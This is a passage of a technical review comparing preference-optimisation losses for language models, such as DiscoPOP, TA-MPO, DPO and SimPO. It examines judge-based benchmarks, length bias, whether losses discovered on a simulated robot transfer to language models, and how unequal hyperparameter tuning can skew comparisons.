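AlpacaEval scores, which depend on a judge's preferences, can also rise much more than other measures of quality. In one comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), preference training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.568 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.163 on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and 0.038 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 0.042 on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed precise instructions such as a word limit.

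Old reference answers are another problem. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports a win rate of about 40% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO, about three times DiscoPOP's. The starting models and training data were different, so DiscoPOP isn't necessarily the worse loss. If a model that small wins about 40% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, the benchmark probably measures how pleasing the answers are more than how capable the model is.

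MT-Bench has become too coarse to compare loss functions. All 11 models in the DiscoPOP study scored between 7.6 and 8.0 out of 10.

### Benchmarks in more recent work

Researchers have added harder prompts more often than they have stopped using model judges. *FocalPO* (2025), a hand-designed loss that concentrates on correctly ranked pairs, was tested on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an early version of GPT-4. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses three benchmarks with model judges. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* still relies mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, but it reports average answer length beside both win rates, so readers can see whether a method merely makes the model write longer answers.

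Tests with checkable answers are the main alternative. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) compares variants of DPO on IFEval and GSM8K, neither of which needs a judge. On IFEval, SFT alone raised the total score of a model with half a billion parameters from 17.1 to 23.0, so the test can detect improvements even in very small models. But IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check, so it would not show whether a model gives better advice or writes a clearer explanation.

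Checkable answers also don't solve the problem of single training runs. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) compares several losses on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, with the same data, learning rate and random seed:

| Loss | Best score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.01 | 54.64 |
| IPO | 55.68 | 45.98 |
| KTO | 56.05 | 54.47 |
| SD-DPO, the paper's own method | 59.17 | 57.98 |

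The three established losses are within 0.4 points of one another at their best, but by the end of training IPO is almost 9 points behind DPO. When to stop training can therefore matter more than which of these losses is used. Using the same seed for all of them removes one source of difference, but doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with another seed.

### Independent tests of DiscoPOP

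TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, includes DiscoPOP as one of its standard losses, so a user can switch to it from DPO by changing one setting. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page states that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, TL;DR and AlpacaEval. This is wrong for TL;DR, where DPO was slightly ahead on most measures. The DiscoPOP paper claims only that the loss outperforms existing methods or is competitive with them.

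Sakana AI's announcement also goes further than the paper, describing DiscoPOP as performing well across "numerous benchmarks, datasets, and base models". The published experiments use two base models: Gemma with 7 billion parameters and, for film reviews, the much older and smaller GPT-2.

Neither page adds a new experiment, and no other group appears to have trained new models with DiscoPOP and published a comparison with well-tuned alternatives. Later papers on hand-designed losses tend to use other baselines. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compares its method with DPO and eight other losses, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and R-DPO, but not DiscoPOP. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* uses SimPO and AlphaDPO, a related loss with an adaptive margin, as its representative baselines. Alfano and colleagues discuss DiscoPOP as related work and suggest it could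 be combined with their learned mirror maps.

DiscoPOP's absence from these comparisons is not evidence that it failed. Researchers often choose baselines that reviewers expect to see, and DiscoPOP has no theory to build on. But its reputation still depends on the original experiments.

A useful new test would have to include several values of β. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust β during training, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 6.6% at β = 0.8 to 19.2% at β = 0.01, a far larger difference than any between DPO and DiscoPOP. The ranking of two methods can also change with β. DPO beat β-DPO, an earlier variant that also adjusts β during training, 19.2% to 16.6% when β started at 0.01, but trailed it 8.7% to 10.8% when β started at 0.1.

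The test would also need repeated training runs. Ten runs with each of the two losses at three values of β would take about 240 GPU-hours, which is less than the original search used for training. Evaluation would take additional time.

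## Carrying a loss from robots to language models

Searching for a loss in a robot simulator takes little compute, but developers of chat assistants can use the result only if it also works on language models. Alfano and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have tested this. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models with losses discovered on the Three-Legged Ant and with TA-MPO, a loss they wrote themselves after studying the discovered ones. The discovered losses did not improve on existing methods. TA-MPO did well, but its training settings may explain part of its advantage.

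### What happened to the discovered losses

The losses with $g$ fixed at the log-sigmoid performed about as well as CPO on language models. This is unsurprising because they are CPO with different constants, although those constants mattered a great deal on the ant.

The losses with a learned $g$, which had done best on the ant, performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues give no scores for either group, so it is unclear whether these losses fell slightly short of CPO or produced unusable models. They also don't say whether they adjusted the learning rate for these losses. That could matter, because evolution fits a loss to the training procedure used during the search. On the ant, each training run made 7,680 updates with two pairs per update, at a learning rate of 0.001. The language-model runs made roughly 440 updates with 64 pairs each, at 0.00005, and used LoRA, which trains small added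 matrices instead of the model's full weights.

Alfano and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. One is that the losses overfitted to the ant task, where the data cover the possible situations well. The ant dataset contains 2.56 million steps from only two ways of walking, whereas 7,000 pairs of answers cover almost none of the conversations a chat model might have. A loss that keeps lowering the probability of rejected answers could therefore raise the probability of bad answers that are absent from the data.

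Researchers could test this by saving the model at several points during training and scoring each copy. If the loss over-optimises, the scores should rise and then fall, and stopping earlier should help. They could also cut the ant data from 1,280 pairs to a few hundred or fewer. If sparse data are the problem, the discovered losses should stop outperforming CPO as the dataset shrinks.

The other explanation concerns the shape of the learned functions. On the ant, their inputs were all log probabilities between −14 and −8, and Alfano and colleagues report that their shape is less regular outside that range. Two trajectories inside the range can differ by at most 6. In a language model, a 200-token answer with an average log probability of −1 per token has a total of −200, and a 300-token answer with the same average has a total of −300, a difference of 100.

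In the simplified formula for the loss found on mixed-quality data, the slope of the preference term is 7.3 at a difference of 2, 45 at a difference of 6 and about 10,900 at a difference of 100. The weight of the SFT term stays at 0.82, so that term would have little effect. The full learned functions could behave even more erratically, because the search did not reward a sensible shape at values that never came up.

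A direct test would keep the learned function unchanged within the range seen on the ant and extend it as a straight line beyond that range. If the altered loss worked on language models, the original function's shape caused the failure. The timing of the failure would also help separate the two explanations. Answers of different lengths have very different log probabilities before training starts, so a badly shaped function should harm training from the first updates, while over-optimisation takes time to develop.

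Nobody appears to have published any of these tests, and both explanations could be right. The language data may also have been a poor test of the losses' strength, which on the ant was greatest when many labels were wrong. Alfano and colleagues don't report flipping any labels in the language datasets.

### How TA-MPO works

TA-MPO stands for temporally aware MPO. Let $t$ be the fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1. Training maximises

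$$\big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\log\pi(y_w)+\alpha(t)\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

The first term is SFT on the chosen answer, and the second is a SimPO term with margin γ. The weight α rises during training, so the policy first learns to imitate and later learns from the comparison. Alfano and colleagues tried three schedules for α:

| Schedule | α(t) | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | At 100% | Average |
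|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $t$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | $t^2$ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | $\sigma(20(t-0.75))$ | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.25 |

This loss draws on two findings from the ant experiments. The search had kept the ordinary SFT term, and the discovered losses kept updating pairs that the policy already ranked correctly. Alfano and colleagues chose SimPO to continue those updates, although their own plots show its updates shrinking on such pairs. The margin γ determines how soon they shrink. The update falls to half strength at Δ = γ/β, where Δ is again the difference in log probability between the two answers. With β at 0.05, as in their experiments, this happens at Δ = 0 for a margin of 0 and at Δ = 200 for a margin of 10. They don't state the margin they used in TA-MPO, so it is hard to know how closely the loss follows the second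 finding. Whatever the margin, its preference term still makes its largest updates on wrongly ranked pairs, unlike the loss found on data with 30% of labels flipped.

The formula also leaves out SimPO's division by answer length. Without that division, the preference term is CPO's with a margin added, and TA-MPO with γ = 0 and α fixed at one half would be CPO multiplied by one half. TA-MPO therefore differs from CPO mainly in its schedule. The schedule didn't come from the search, since the discovered losses don't change during training.

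### Results on AlpacaEval

Alfano and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on Argilla DPO Mix 7K, the dataset used in the DiscoPOP search, and on Capybara 7K, another set of preference pairs. They also trained Mistral 7B on DPO Mix. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4's. The table gives win rates in percent, with length-controlled win rates in brackets. The standard errors are 1.6 or 1.7 points for the plain win rates and 0.1 to 0.3 points for the length-controlled ones.

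| Loss | Gemma, DPO Mix | Gemma, Capybara | Mistral, DPO Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| ORPO | 27.4 (21.5) | 28.2 (24.2) | 28.0 (21.1) |
| DPO | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| TA-MPO, schedule 1 | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, schedule 2 | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
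| TA-MPO, schedule 3 | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

These win rates are not comparable with those in the DiscoPOP study by Lu and colleagues. DPO wins 30.7% of comparisons here with Gemma and DPO Mix, but 11.2% in that study. The different judge probably explains much of the gap, though the training also differed.

TA-MPO with schedule 3 has the highest plain win rate in every column. On Mistral it leads DPO by 8.8 points, or 3.8 combined standard errors. Its leads over the best hand-designed loss are smaller on Gemma. On DPO Mix it leads SimPO by 2.9 points (1.2 combined standard errors), and on Capybara it leads DPO by 1.5 points (0.6 combined standard errors).

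Length control removes almost all of schedule 3's advantage over DPO. Averaged over all three columns, schedule 3 beats DPO by 38.8% to 33.8% on plain win rate, but by only 31.2% to 31.1% with length control. In the length-controlled results, DPO wins by 1.9 points on Gemma with DPO Mix and loses by 1.0 and 1.1 points in the other two columns. The TA-MPO models probably wrote longer answers and scored higher with the judge because of it.

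Alfano and colleagues write in their abstract that the loss significantly outperforms existing baselines. That holds against CPO and ORPO, which schedule 3 beats in every column by at least 6.5 points on plain win rate and 7.2 points on length-controlled win rate. As far as the reported settings show, CPO and ORPO trained for the same number of epochs and at the same learning rate as TA-MPO, so this is the fairest comparison in the table.

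The robot results would also have led researchers to the wrong schedule for language models. On all four versions of the ant data for which Alfano and colleagues report TA-MPO scores, schedule 2 came first, schedule 1 second and schedule 3 last. On mixed-quality data, they scored 3,088, 2,730 and 2,256 respectively, while SFT alone scored 2,344. On language models, the order is reversed in all three columns, with or without length control. Schedule 2 is now the worst of the three, and it loses to DPO on Gemma with both datasets.

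### The training settings

Alfano and colleagues trained TA-MPO for four epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. For DPO and SimPO, they ran three epochs of SFT at the same rate, then one epoch of preference training at 0.0000005, a hundred times lower.

Schedule 3 has almost the same timing as this two-phase training. It is almost pure SFT for the first half of training, it reaches equal weights exactly when the other methods switch to preferences, and its average preference weight of 0.25 is equivalent to one epoch out of four. Apart from the smoother transition and whatever margin TA-MPO used, it therefore differs in practice from SFT followed by SimPO mainly in the learning rate in the last epoch.

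With an Adam-type optimiser, the usual choice for language models, one update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate 100 times smaller, the 110 or so updates in the preference epoch could move a weight about as far in total as a single SFT update. The epoch must still have had some effect, since DPO finished 10.6 points ahead of SimPO on Capybara after the same kind of SFT phase. But the table has no row for SFT alone, so readers can't tell how much either method gained from its preference epoch. The missing control is three epochs of SFT followed by one epoch of SimPO, all at a learning rate of 0.00005. If it matched schedule 3, the new loss would add only the convenience of a single training phase.

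Alfano and colleagues varied SimPO's margin, γ. On DPO Mix, raising it from 2 to 10 lifted the win rate from 32.5% to 33.6%, which reduces schedule 3's lead to 1.8 points, or about 0.7 standard errors. On Capybara, the win rate stayed between 27.0% and 28.0% for every value from 0 to 10. SimPO's Capybara win rate in the main comparison, 27.3% (23.6% with length control), doesn't match any of these runs, whose length-controlled win rates are all at least 25.0%.

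SimPO may also have done worse because Alfano and colleagues set β to 0.05, far below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. If their SimPO baseline divides by length, β times the difference between two answers is close to zero, and raising γ from 5 to 10 changes the size of the updates by less than 1%. Those two runs would then be nearly repeats, yet their length-controlled win rates on DPO Mix are 28.2% and 27.1%. In that case, chance alone could produce gaps as large as schedule 3's length-controlled leads over DPO.

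A further experiment added a constant SFT term to SimPO at γ = 1. The plain win rate rose from 27.5% to 35.1% on Capybara but fell from 30.6% to 30.3% on DPO Mix. The length-controlled win rate rose by 2.7 points on Capybara and 1.2 points on DPO Mix. Alfano and colleagues conclude that the margin, the SFT term and the changing weights each help, so every insight from the robot experiments transfers. The evidence for the changing weights comes mostly from schedule 3. Schedule 2 did worse than the constant mixture on both datasets, and schedule 1 did worse on Capybara and only 1.2 points better on DPO Mix.

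The design advice that carried over from the ant to language models was to keep an SFT term and to keep learning from pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The formulas that evolution found and the ranking of the schedules did not carry over. Even the advice is too loose to determine a loss, since another version of the paper presents a different one, Constrained Linear Policy Optimization, as the product of the same analysis.

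### Transfer in reinforcement learning

Learned rules for ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, have a better record in new environments. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used a search to determine both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. They ran the search only on toy environments, but agents using the resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient, reached what the researchers call non-trivial performance on Atari video games.

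Losses found by searching over formulas can also transfer to new tasks. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) represented each loss as a graph of mathematical operations. Starting from scratch on simple control and grid tasks, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method. Starting from DQN, an established algorithm for Atari games, it produced two new losses that worked well on other control tasks, grid tasks and Atari. Both resembled recent hand-designed methods for stopping an agent from overestimating the value of its actions. This resemblance is an independent reason to expect the losses to work elsewhere, because overestimation also occurs outside the tasks used in the search. The MPO losses with a learned $g$ have no comparable support outside the ant task.

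The choice of search environments affects how well a rule transfers. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that rules such as Learned Policy Gradient still perform worse in unfamiliar environments. Their method, GROOVE, automatically picks search environments where the current rule falls well short of what an agent could achieve. The rule it found using only grid worlds did significantly better on Atari than Learned Policy Gradient.

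Larger searches use many environments at once. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page describes Disco57, a rule found by searching on 57 Atari games. It was then applied without further adjustment to ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games and 3D tasks that the search had not used. The researchers later added ProcGen and other environments to the search, which produced a second rule, Disco103. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the underlying paper in *Nature*, the more varied search gave a stronger rule.

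These successes don't imply that the ant losses should have worked on language models. An agent playing a new game collects experience and receives rewards, so it can find and correct mistakes caused by a poorly suited rule. Offline preference optimisation gives the policy no such feedback. The step from a grid world to Atari is also arguably smaller than the step from a robot's joints to written answers. And researchers don't yet know which kind of search gives the most transferable rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between approaches.

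Hand-designed losses can also move from chat models to robots. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a robot controller that samples several pairings of a task description and a movement for the same instruction. A second model scores how well each description matches its movement, and the best and worst pairings form a preference pair for SimPO. The researchers chose SimPO over DPO because it performed similarly and saved memory by not needing a reference policy. However, the part of the controller they trained is a vision-language model, so the loss is still applied to the kind of policy it was designed for.

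Each loss in the MPO search evolved on a single task and one version of the dataset, so it was exposed to far less variety than the losses in the Disco searches. A search that scored every candidate on several robots, with different amounts of data and trajectories of different lengths, would address both explanations that Alfano and colleagues give, because it would expose the learned function to a wider range of log probabilities and penalise losses that work only when data are plentiful. Scoring each candidate on five such tasks would take about five times the compute, or about 330,000 training runs per loss, which is still feasible for small simulated robots.

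## Giving hand-designed methods the same tuning

TA-MPO may owe part of its lead over SimPO to a learning rate a hundred times higher during preference training. Most comparisons of losses have some version of this problem, because every run also needs a learning rate, a value of β, a number of epochs, sometimes a margin, a decision about SFT, and a rule for choosing which saved copy of the model to test. These comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of the loss and all these other choices.

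The settings can easily matter more than the formula. In *LSC-DPO*, changing β almost tripled DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, IPO lost almost ten points between its best checkpoint and its last. A researcher who tests one method at its best checkpoint and another at the end of training could therefore measure a large gap between two equally good losses.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that DPO is sensitive to the combination of learning rate and β. This makes sense because the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy can move, while β determines how far the loss pushes it. If the learning rate is too low for the policy to get near the limit set by β, changing β will have little effect. A sweep over β at a single learning rate can therefore miss DPO's best result. The same study found that good configurations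 do not reliably transfer to other model sizes or preference datasets, so a researcher can't tune DPO once and rely on those settings for a strong baseline everywhere.

### Three meanings of equal tuning

Researchers can give two losses equal treatment in at least three ways, and each answers a different question.

| Kind of equality | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings | Train every loss with one recipe | Does replacing the loss in this recipe improve the model? |
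| Same number of runs | Let every method try *n* settings and keep its best | Which loss gives the better model for this tuning budget? |
| Each at its best | Tune every method until further runs stop helping | Which loss can produce the best model? |

The winner can depend on the question. Suppose there are four possible settings. Loss A scores 10, 11, 12 and 13 with them, and loss B scores 4, 6, 12 and 16. If a researcher tries $n$ settings at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

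$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

where $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the scores at all $N$ settings, sorted from lowest to highest.

| | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 13 |
| Loss B | 9.5 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 16 |

Loss A is better for someone who can do only one run, and loss B is better for someone who can do three. A paper that reports only one of these columns could recommend either loss without misreporting its results, depending on which column it includes.

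Using the same settings for every loss takes the least compute, but settings tuned for one loss, such as DPO, give that loss an advantage. The same β also has different effects under different losses. Early in training, DPO needs about twice the β of IPO to hold the policy equally close to the reference.

Giving every loss the same number of runs is a problem because some losses have more constants to tune. *SimPER* (2025) counts one in DPO's loss and two in SimPO's, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) counts three in KTO's. A grid with four learning rates and five values of each constant takes 20 runs for DPO, 100 for SimPO and 500 for KTO. If each loss gets only 20 runs, they cover all of DPO's grid but 4% of KTO's. Running the full grids instead gives KTO 25 times as many chances to score well as DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025)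 similarly notes that two of its own baselines, SimPO and KTO, benefit from their additional constants.

Comparing each method at its best comes closest to testing which formula is better, but it always favours a loss that contains another as a special case. For example, α-DPO has a constant that turns it into SimPO at 0 and DPO at 1, so with unlimited tuning it can't do worse than either, even if the values in between are useless. The same is true of the MPO family, which contains DPO. To show that it is better, such a family has to win by more than its extra freedom would produce by chance, on data not used for tuning.

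### The tuning budget in the DiscoPOP study

Lu and colleagues used β = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.0000005 and two epochs for every loss in the search. These settings came from the recipe for Hugging Face's released DPO model, so they had been chosen for DPO with the same starting model and data. No one had tuned settings this way for SLiC, KTO or any of GPT-4's candidates, so this part of the design favours DPO.

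The search, by contrast, favors the discovered losses. It tried about 100 candidates and kept those that did well with this recipe, whereas the hand-designed losses had one setting each. GPT-4 was also invited in its prompt to define extra constants inside its functions. In the printed run, nine of the 14 candidates that reached training have named constants, such as a margin of 0.1 or a decay of 0.9. One candidate was DPO with β halved, so its run tuned DPO but was counted as a test of a new loss. It scored 7.869, against 7.888 for the original.

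For SLiC and KTO, both differences favour the discovered losses. For DPO, one favours the discovered losses and the other favours DPO, and nothing in the study shows which is larger. The summarisation test is more even in one respect, because Lu and colleagues kept the same recipe for TL;DR and DPO's settings don't reliably transfer between datasets. DPO may therefore have lost much of its initial advantage there, but it still did about as well as DiscoPOP.

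The results are relevant to whether someone who already uses this recipe, with this model and similar data, should replace the loss. But to find out whether DiscoPOP is the better loss, Lu and colleagues would have needed to give DPO a comparable tuning budget. A grid of ten values of β and ten learning rates would take about 400 GPU-hours, the same as the search. They could then have picked the DPO model with the best MT-Bench score, as the search picked its candidates, and compared it with DiscoPOP on tasks they had not used to select either one.

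### The tuning budget on the ant

On the Three-Legged Ant, Alfano and colleagues tuned the hand-designed losses separately for each dataset but kept the discovered losses' settings fixed. This is quite generous to the hand-designed losses, because a developer with real preference data usually doesn't know how many labels are wrong and has no simulator in which to compare settings.

The search for each discovered loss used 65,536 training runs, all scored by the true reward. With that many runs, a researcher could test about 2,600 settings of DPO with 25 agents each. Alfano and colleagues don't give the size of their grids for the hand-designed losses, but they were surely much smaller.

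If a loss has only one constant, the difference in budget matters less than these numbers suggest, because ten or twenty values of β will usually come close to the best one. Which settings the tuning could change matters more. Alfano and colleagues say that they tuned the settings specific to each method, but they list a single learning rate, 0.001, and a fixed schedule of 12 epochs. DPO, IPO, SimPO and R-DPO all spent ten of those epochs on SFT and two on preferences. The evolution strategy had 256 generations to find losses that work at this learning rate, while the hand-designed losses apparently had to use it whether or not it suited them.

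CPO was also at a disadvantage because the formula that Alfano and colleagues list for it gives the SFT term and the preference term equal weight, which leaves only β to tune. The evolution strategy could also change the relative weight of the two terms, and the loss it found with $g$ fixed is a version of CPO with a different weighting. A tuned CPO with the same freedom might have scored well above 2,000 on data with 30% of labels flipped.

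A fairer test would vary the learning rate, the weight of any SFT term and the number of SFT epochs for each hand-designed loss, running a few hundred combinations on each dataset. Testing 200 combinations, with 25 agents for each, would take 5,000 trainings per loss and dataset, less than a tenth of one search. Some of the gap at 30% flips would probably remain, because it is so large and agents trained with DPO, IPO and SimPO ended below the agent they started from even after tuning. On clean data, where the best discovered loss leads LPO by 157 points, better tuning could easily reverse the order.

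### Comparing whole curves

Sweeping a setting gives more information than choosing one value. Lu and colleagues ran one such sweep, over β, in their experiment on IMDb film reviews. They started with a GPT-2 model that had been through SFT on the reviews and trained it to continue a review positively from its first two to eight tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They trained for three epochs at each of nine values of β, from 0.01 to 5, and measured the reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

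| β | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | DiscoPOP gets stuck on negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15 |
| 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | DiscoPOP has a higher reward and a lower KL divergence than DPO |
| 0.5, 1 | Both losses do worse than at low β, but DiscoPOP generally keeps a higher reward |
| 2.5, 5 | DiscoPOP's training collapses |

Lu and colleagues include β = 0.25 in their plots but do not discuss it separately.

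A comparison needs both reward and KL divergence because a higher reward may only mean that the policy has moved farther from the reference policy. Suppose loss A reaches a reward of 0.80 at a KL divergence of 4, and loss B reaches 0.90 at a divergence of 9. B could be the better loss, or it could just be constraining the policy less. If A reaches 0.93 at a divergence of 9 with a smaller β, then A is better at that distance and the first comparison was misleading.

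The same β means different things for different losses, so it is better to compare them using a curve through all the values of β, which shows how much reward each loss can obtain at each distance from the reference policy. If one loss's curve is above the other's everywhere, that loss is better on this task. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much drift from the reference policy the developer can accept. A loss that is only DPO with a rescaled β would produce the same curve as DPO, but the same β would correspond to a different point on it.

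The IMDb results are thus better evidence for DiscoPOP than a single win rate, but they have weaknesses. The averages come from ten rounds of generation with each trained model, so they don't show how much retraining would change the results. Lu and colleagues also used only one learning rate. They describe the KL divergence as rising at β = 0.5 and 1, even though a larger β should hold the policy closer to the reference. They don't explain the rise, which an unsuitable learning rate might have caused.

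The plotted curves also leave out the three values of β at which DiscoPOP failed. This is reasonable for comparing how well losses do when training works, but it hides a difference in reliability. It also leaves out DPO's result at β = 0.01, the value at which DPO had its highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in *LSC-DPO*. The model and task were different there, but a developer who sweeps β would probably include 0.01, and with DiscoPOP that run could fail.

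### Hand-designed losses under equal tuning

Hand-designed losses have also gained and lost advantages through tuning. In the most careful study, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses on fixed preference pairs. For each loss, they tried at least 24 combinations (six or more values of β and four learning rates), and they repeated this for several models and tasks.

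Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no β, so they needed changes before they could be compared fairly with the others. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried removing the SFT term and running SFT as a separate stage first. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, length-controlled (LC) on AlpacaEval 2 and plain on Arena-Hard.

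| Method | SFT stage first | SFT term in the loss | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, original form | no | yes | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO | yes | yes | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO | yes | no | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT, original form | no | yes | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT | yes | no | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| DPO | yes | no | 23.4 | 17.5 |

In its original single-stage form, ORPO trails DPO by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. With a separate SFT stage, it leads by 0.7 points, which is less than one combined standard error. Extra tuning doesn't explain the improvement, since Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, epochs and SFT weight for the original form and only three learning rates for the two-stage form. The result also casts doubt on TA-MPO's lead over ORPO and CPO, because both of those methods ran in a single stage.

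Adding a tuned β again improved both losses, by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on AlpacaEval 2. On TL;DR, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points, so someone who left ASFT's β at its implicit value of 1 would have concluded that the loss barely works. DiscoPOP's length-controlled lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.0 points, smaller than any of these gains.

After tuning, the eight losses were close together on TL;DR. Seven of them won between 90.2% and 92.6% of 500 comparisons with the reference summaries, and ASFT won 87.2%. The SFT model won only 35.6%, so the task left plenty of room for a difference to appear. On harder tasks, the losses split into two groups:

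| Loss | Form | Arena-Hard win rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5 |

A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down, whatever the gap between them. Every pairwise loss did better than every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so the four pairwise losses would take the top four places by chance with probability 1/70, or 0.014. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same split on all their measures for this model and for Mistral 7B. It also held when they averaged each loss's three best settings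 on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama, so a single lucky configuration is unlikely to explain it.

They suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity on changes that don't improve its rankings. Even when a model already ranks two answers correctly, a pointwise loss can still fall if the model shifts its scores for all answers to that prompt by the same amount. A pairwise loss doesn't change under such a shift, which leaves more capacity for pairs the model still gets wrong. The model has enough capacity for both kinds of progress on easy tasks, but they argue that it has too little for either on very hard ones, which would explain why the groups were less distinct with a 3-billion-parameter model.

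Within the pairwise group, the differences are small enough that the confidence intervals overlap. Gorbatovski and colleagues call ORPO the best overall at 8 billion parameters, but the overlap better fits the claim in their introduction that all methods perform similarly to DPO or worse after tuning.

This matters for discovered losses because DiscoPOP and the preference terms in the MPO family are also pairwise. The searches mostly varied the shape of a pairwise loss, and in this study the choice of pairwise loss made little difference. In the printed DiscoPOP run, GPT-4 proposed one pointwise loss that reached training. It scored 7.525, fourth from the bottom of the 14, which agrees with the later finding but comes from only one run.

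The ranking of losses can depend on the SFT stage even when each loss is well tuned. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used 1% to 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did best, and ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO at 3%. With about 10% of the data, every loss reached at least 95% of its score with the full data. But Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings they had found with the full SFT data, so some of the changes in rank may come from settings that didn't suit the smaller amounts.

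*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tests more losses on a smaller model. It trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20 variants of DPO, with five random seeds each, for 100 runs in total. DPO itself averages 49.76%, and no variant is significantly better. SimPO is significantly worse, at 38.23%. The study estimates that the choice of loss changes results by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for the training paradigm and 50 for model size. It compares these findings to research on GANs, a family of image generators, where a controlled 2018 study found that most variants did not significantly outperform the original.

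The study found no significant winner, but it could detect only large differences. Scores for DPO varied by 2.27 points between runs, and the study used a strict significance threshold of 0.0026 because it made so many comparisons. With five runs per loss, a variant would have to lead DPO by about six points to count as significant. The test would miss a two-point improvement, roughly what Lu and colleagues claim for DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval.

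SimPO's result is also hard to reconcile with the work of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where a tuned SimPO did at least as well as DPO on Arena-Hard. Differences in tasks and model sizes may explain this, but so may unsuitable settings, which are unusually easy to choose for SimPO because it needs a much larger β than DPO. Such settings can cause gaps much larger than the 11.5 points seen here.

### Which baselines to include

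SFT alone should be in every comparison, trained for as long as the other methods. It was the best hand-designed entry on the ant at 30% flips, and the TA-MPO results are hard to interpret without it. It also shows how large a new loss's improvement is relative to the whole gain from preference training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, DPO wins 73.3% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from (a gain of 176 Elo points). A new loss that adds two percentage points to a win rate adds little to a gain of that size.

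A well-tuned DPO is the other essential baseline. The next most useful baselines are losses that resemble the discovered one. For DiscoPOP, these are the exponential loss and CELL, an equal mixture of the logistic and exponential losses. Lu and colleagues included CELL in their IMDb sweep of β, but tested it only at β = 0.05 on chat and summarisation. For the MPO losses, the similar losses are CPO with an adjustable SFT weight, and LPO, which came closest on clean data.

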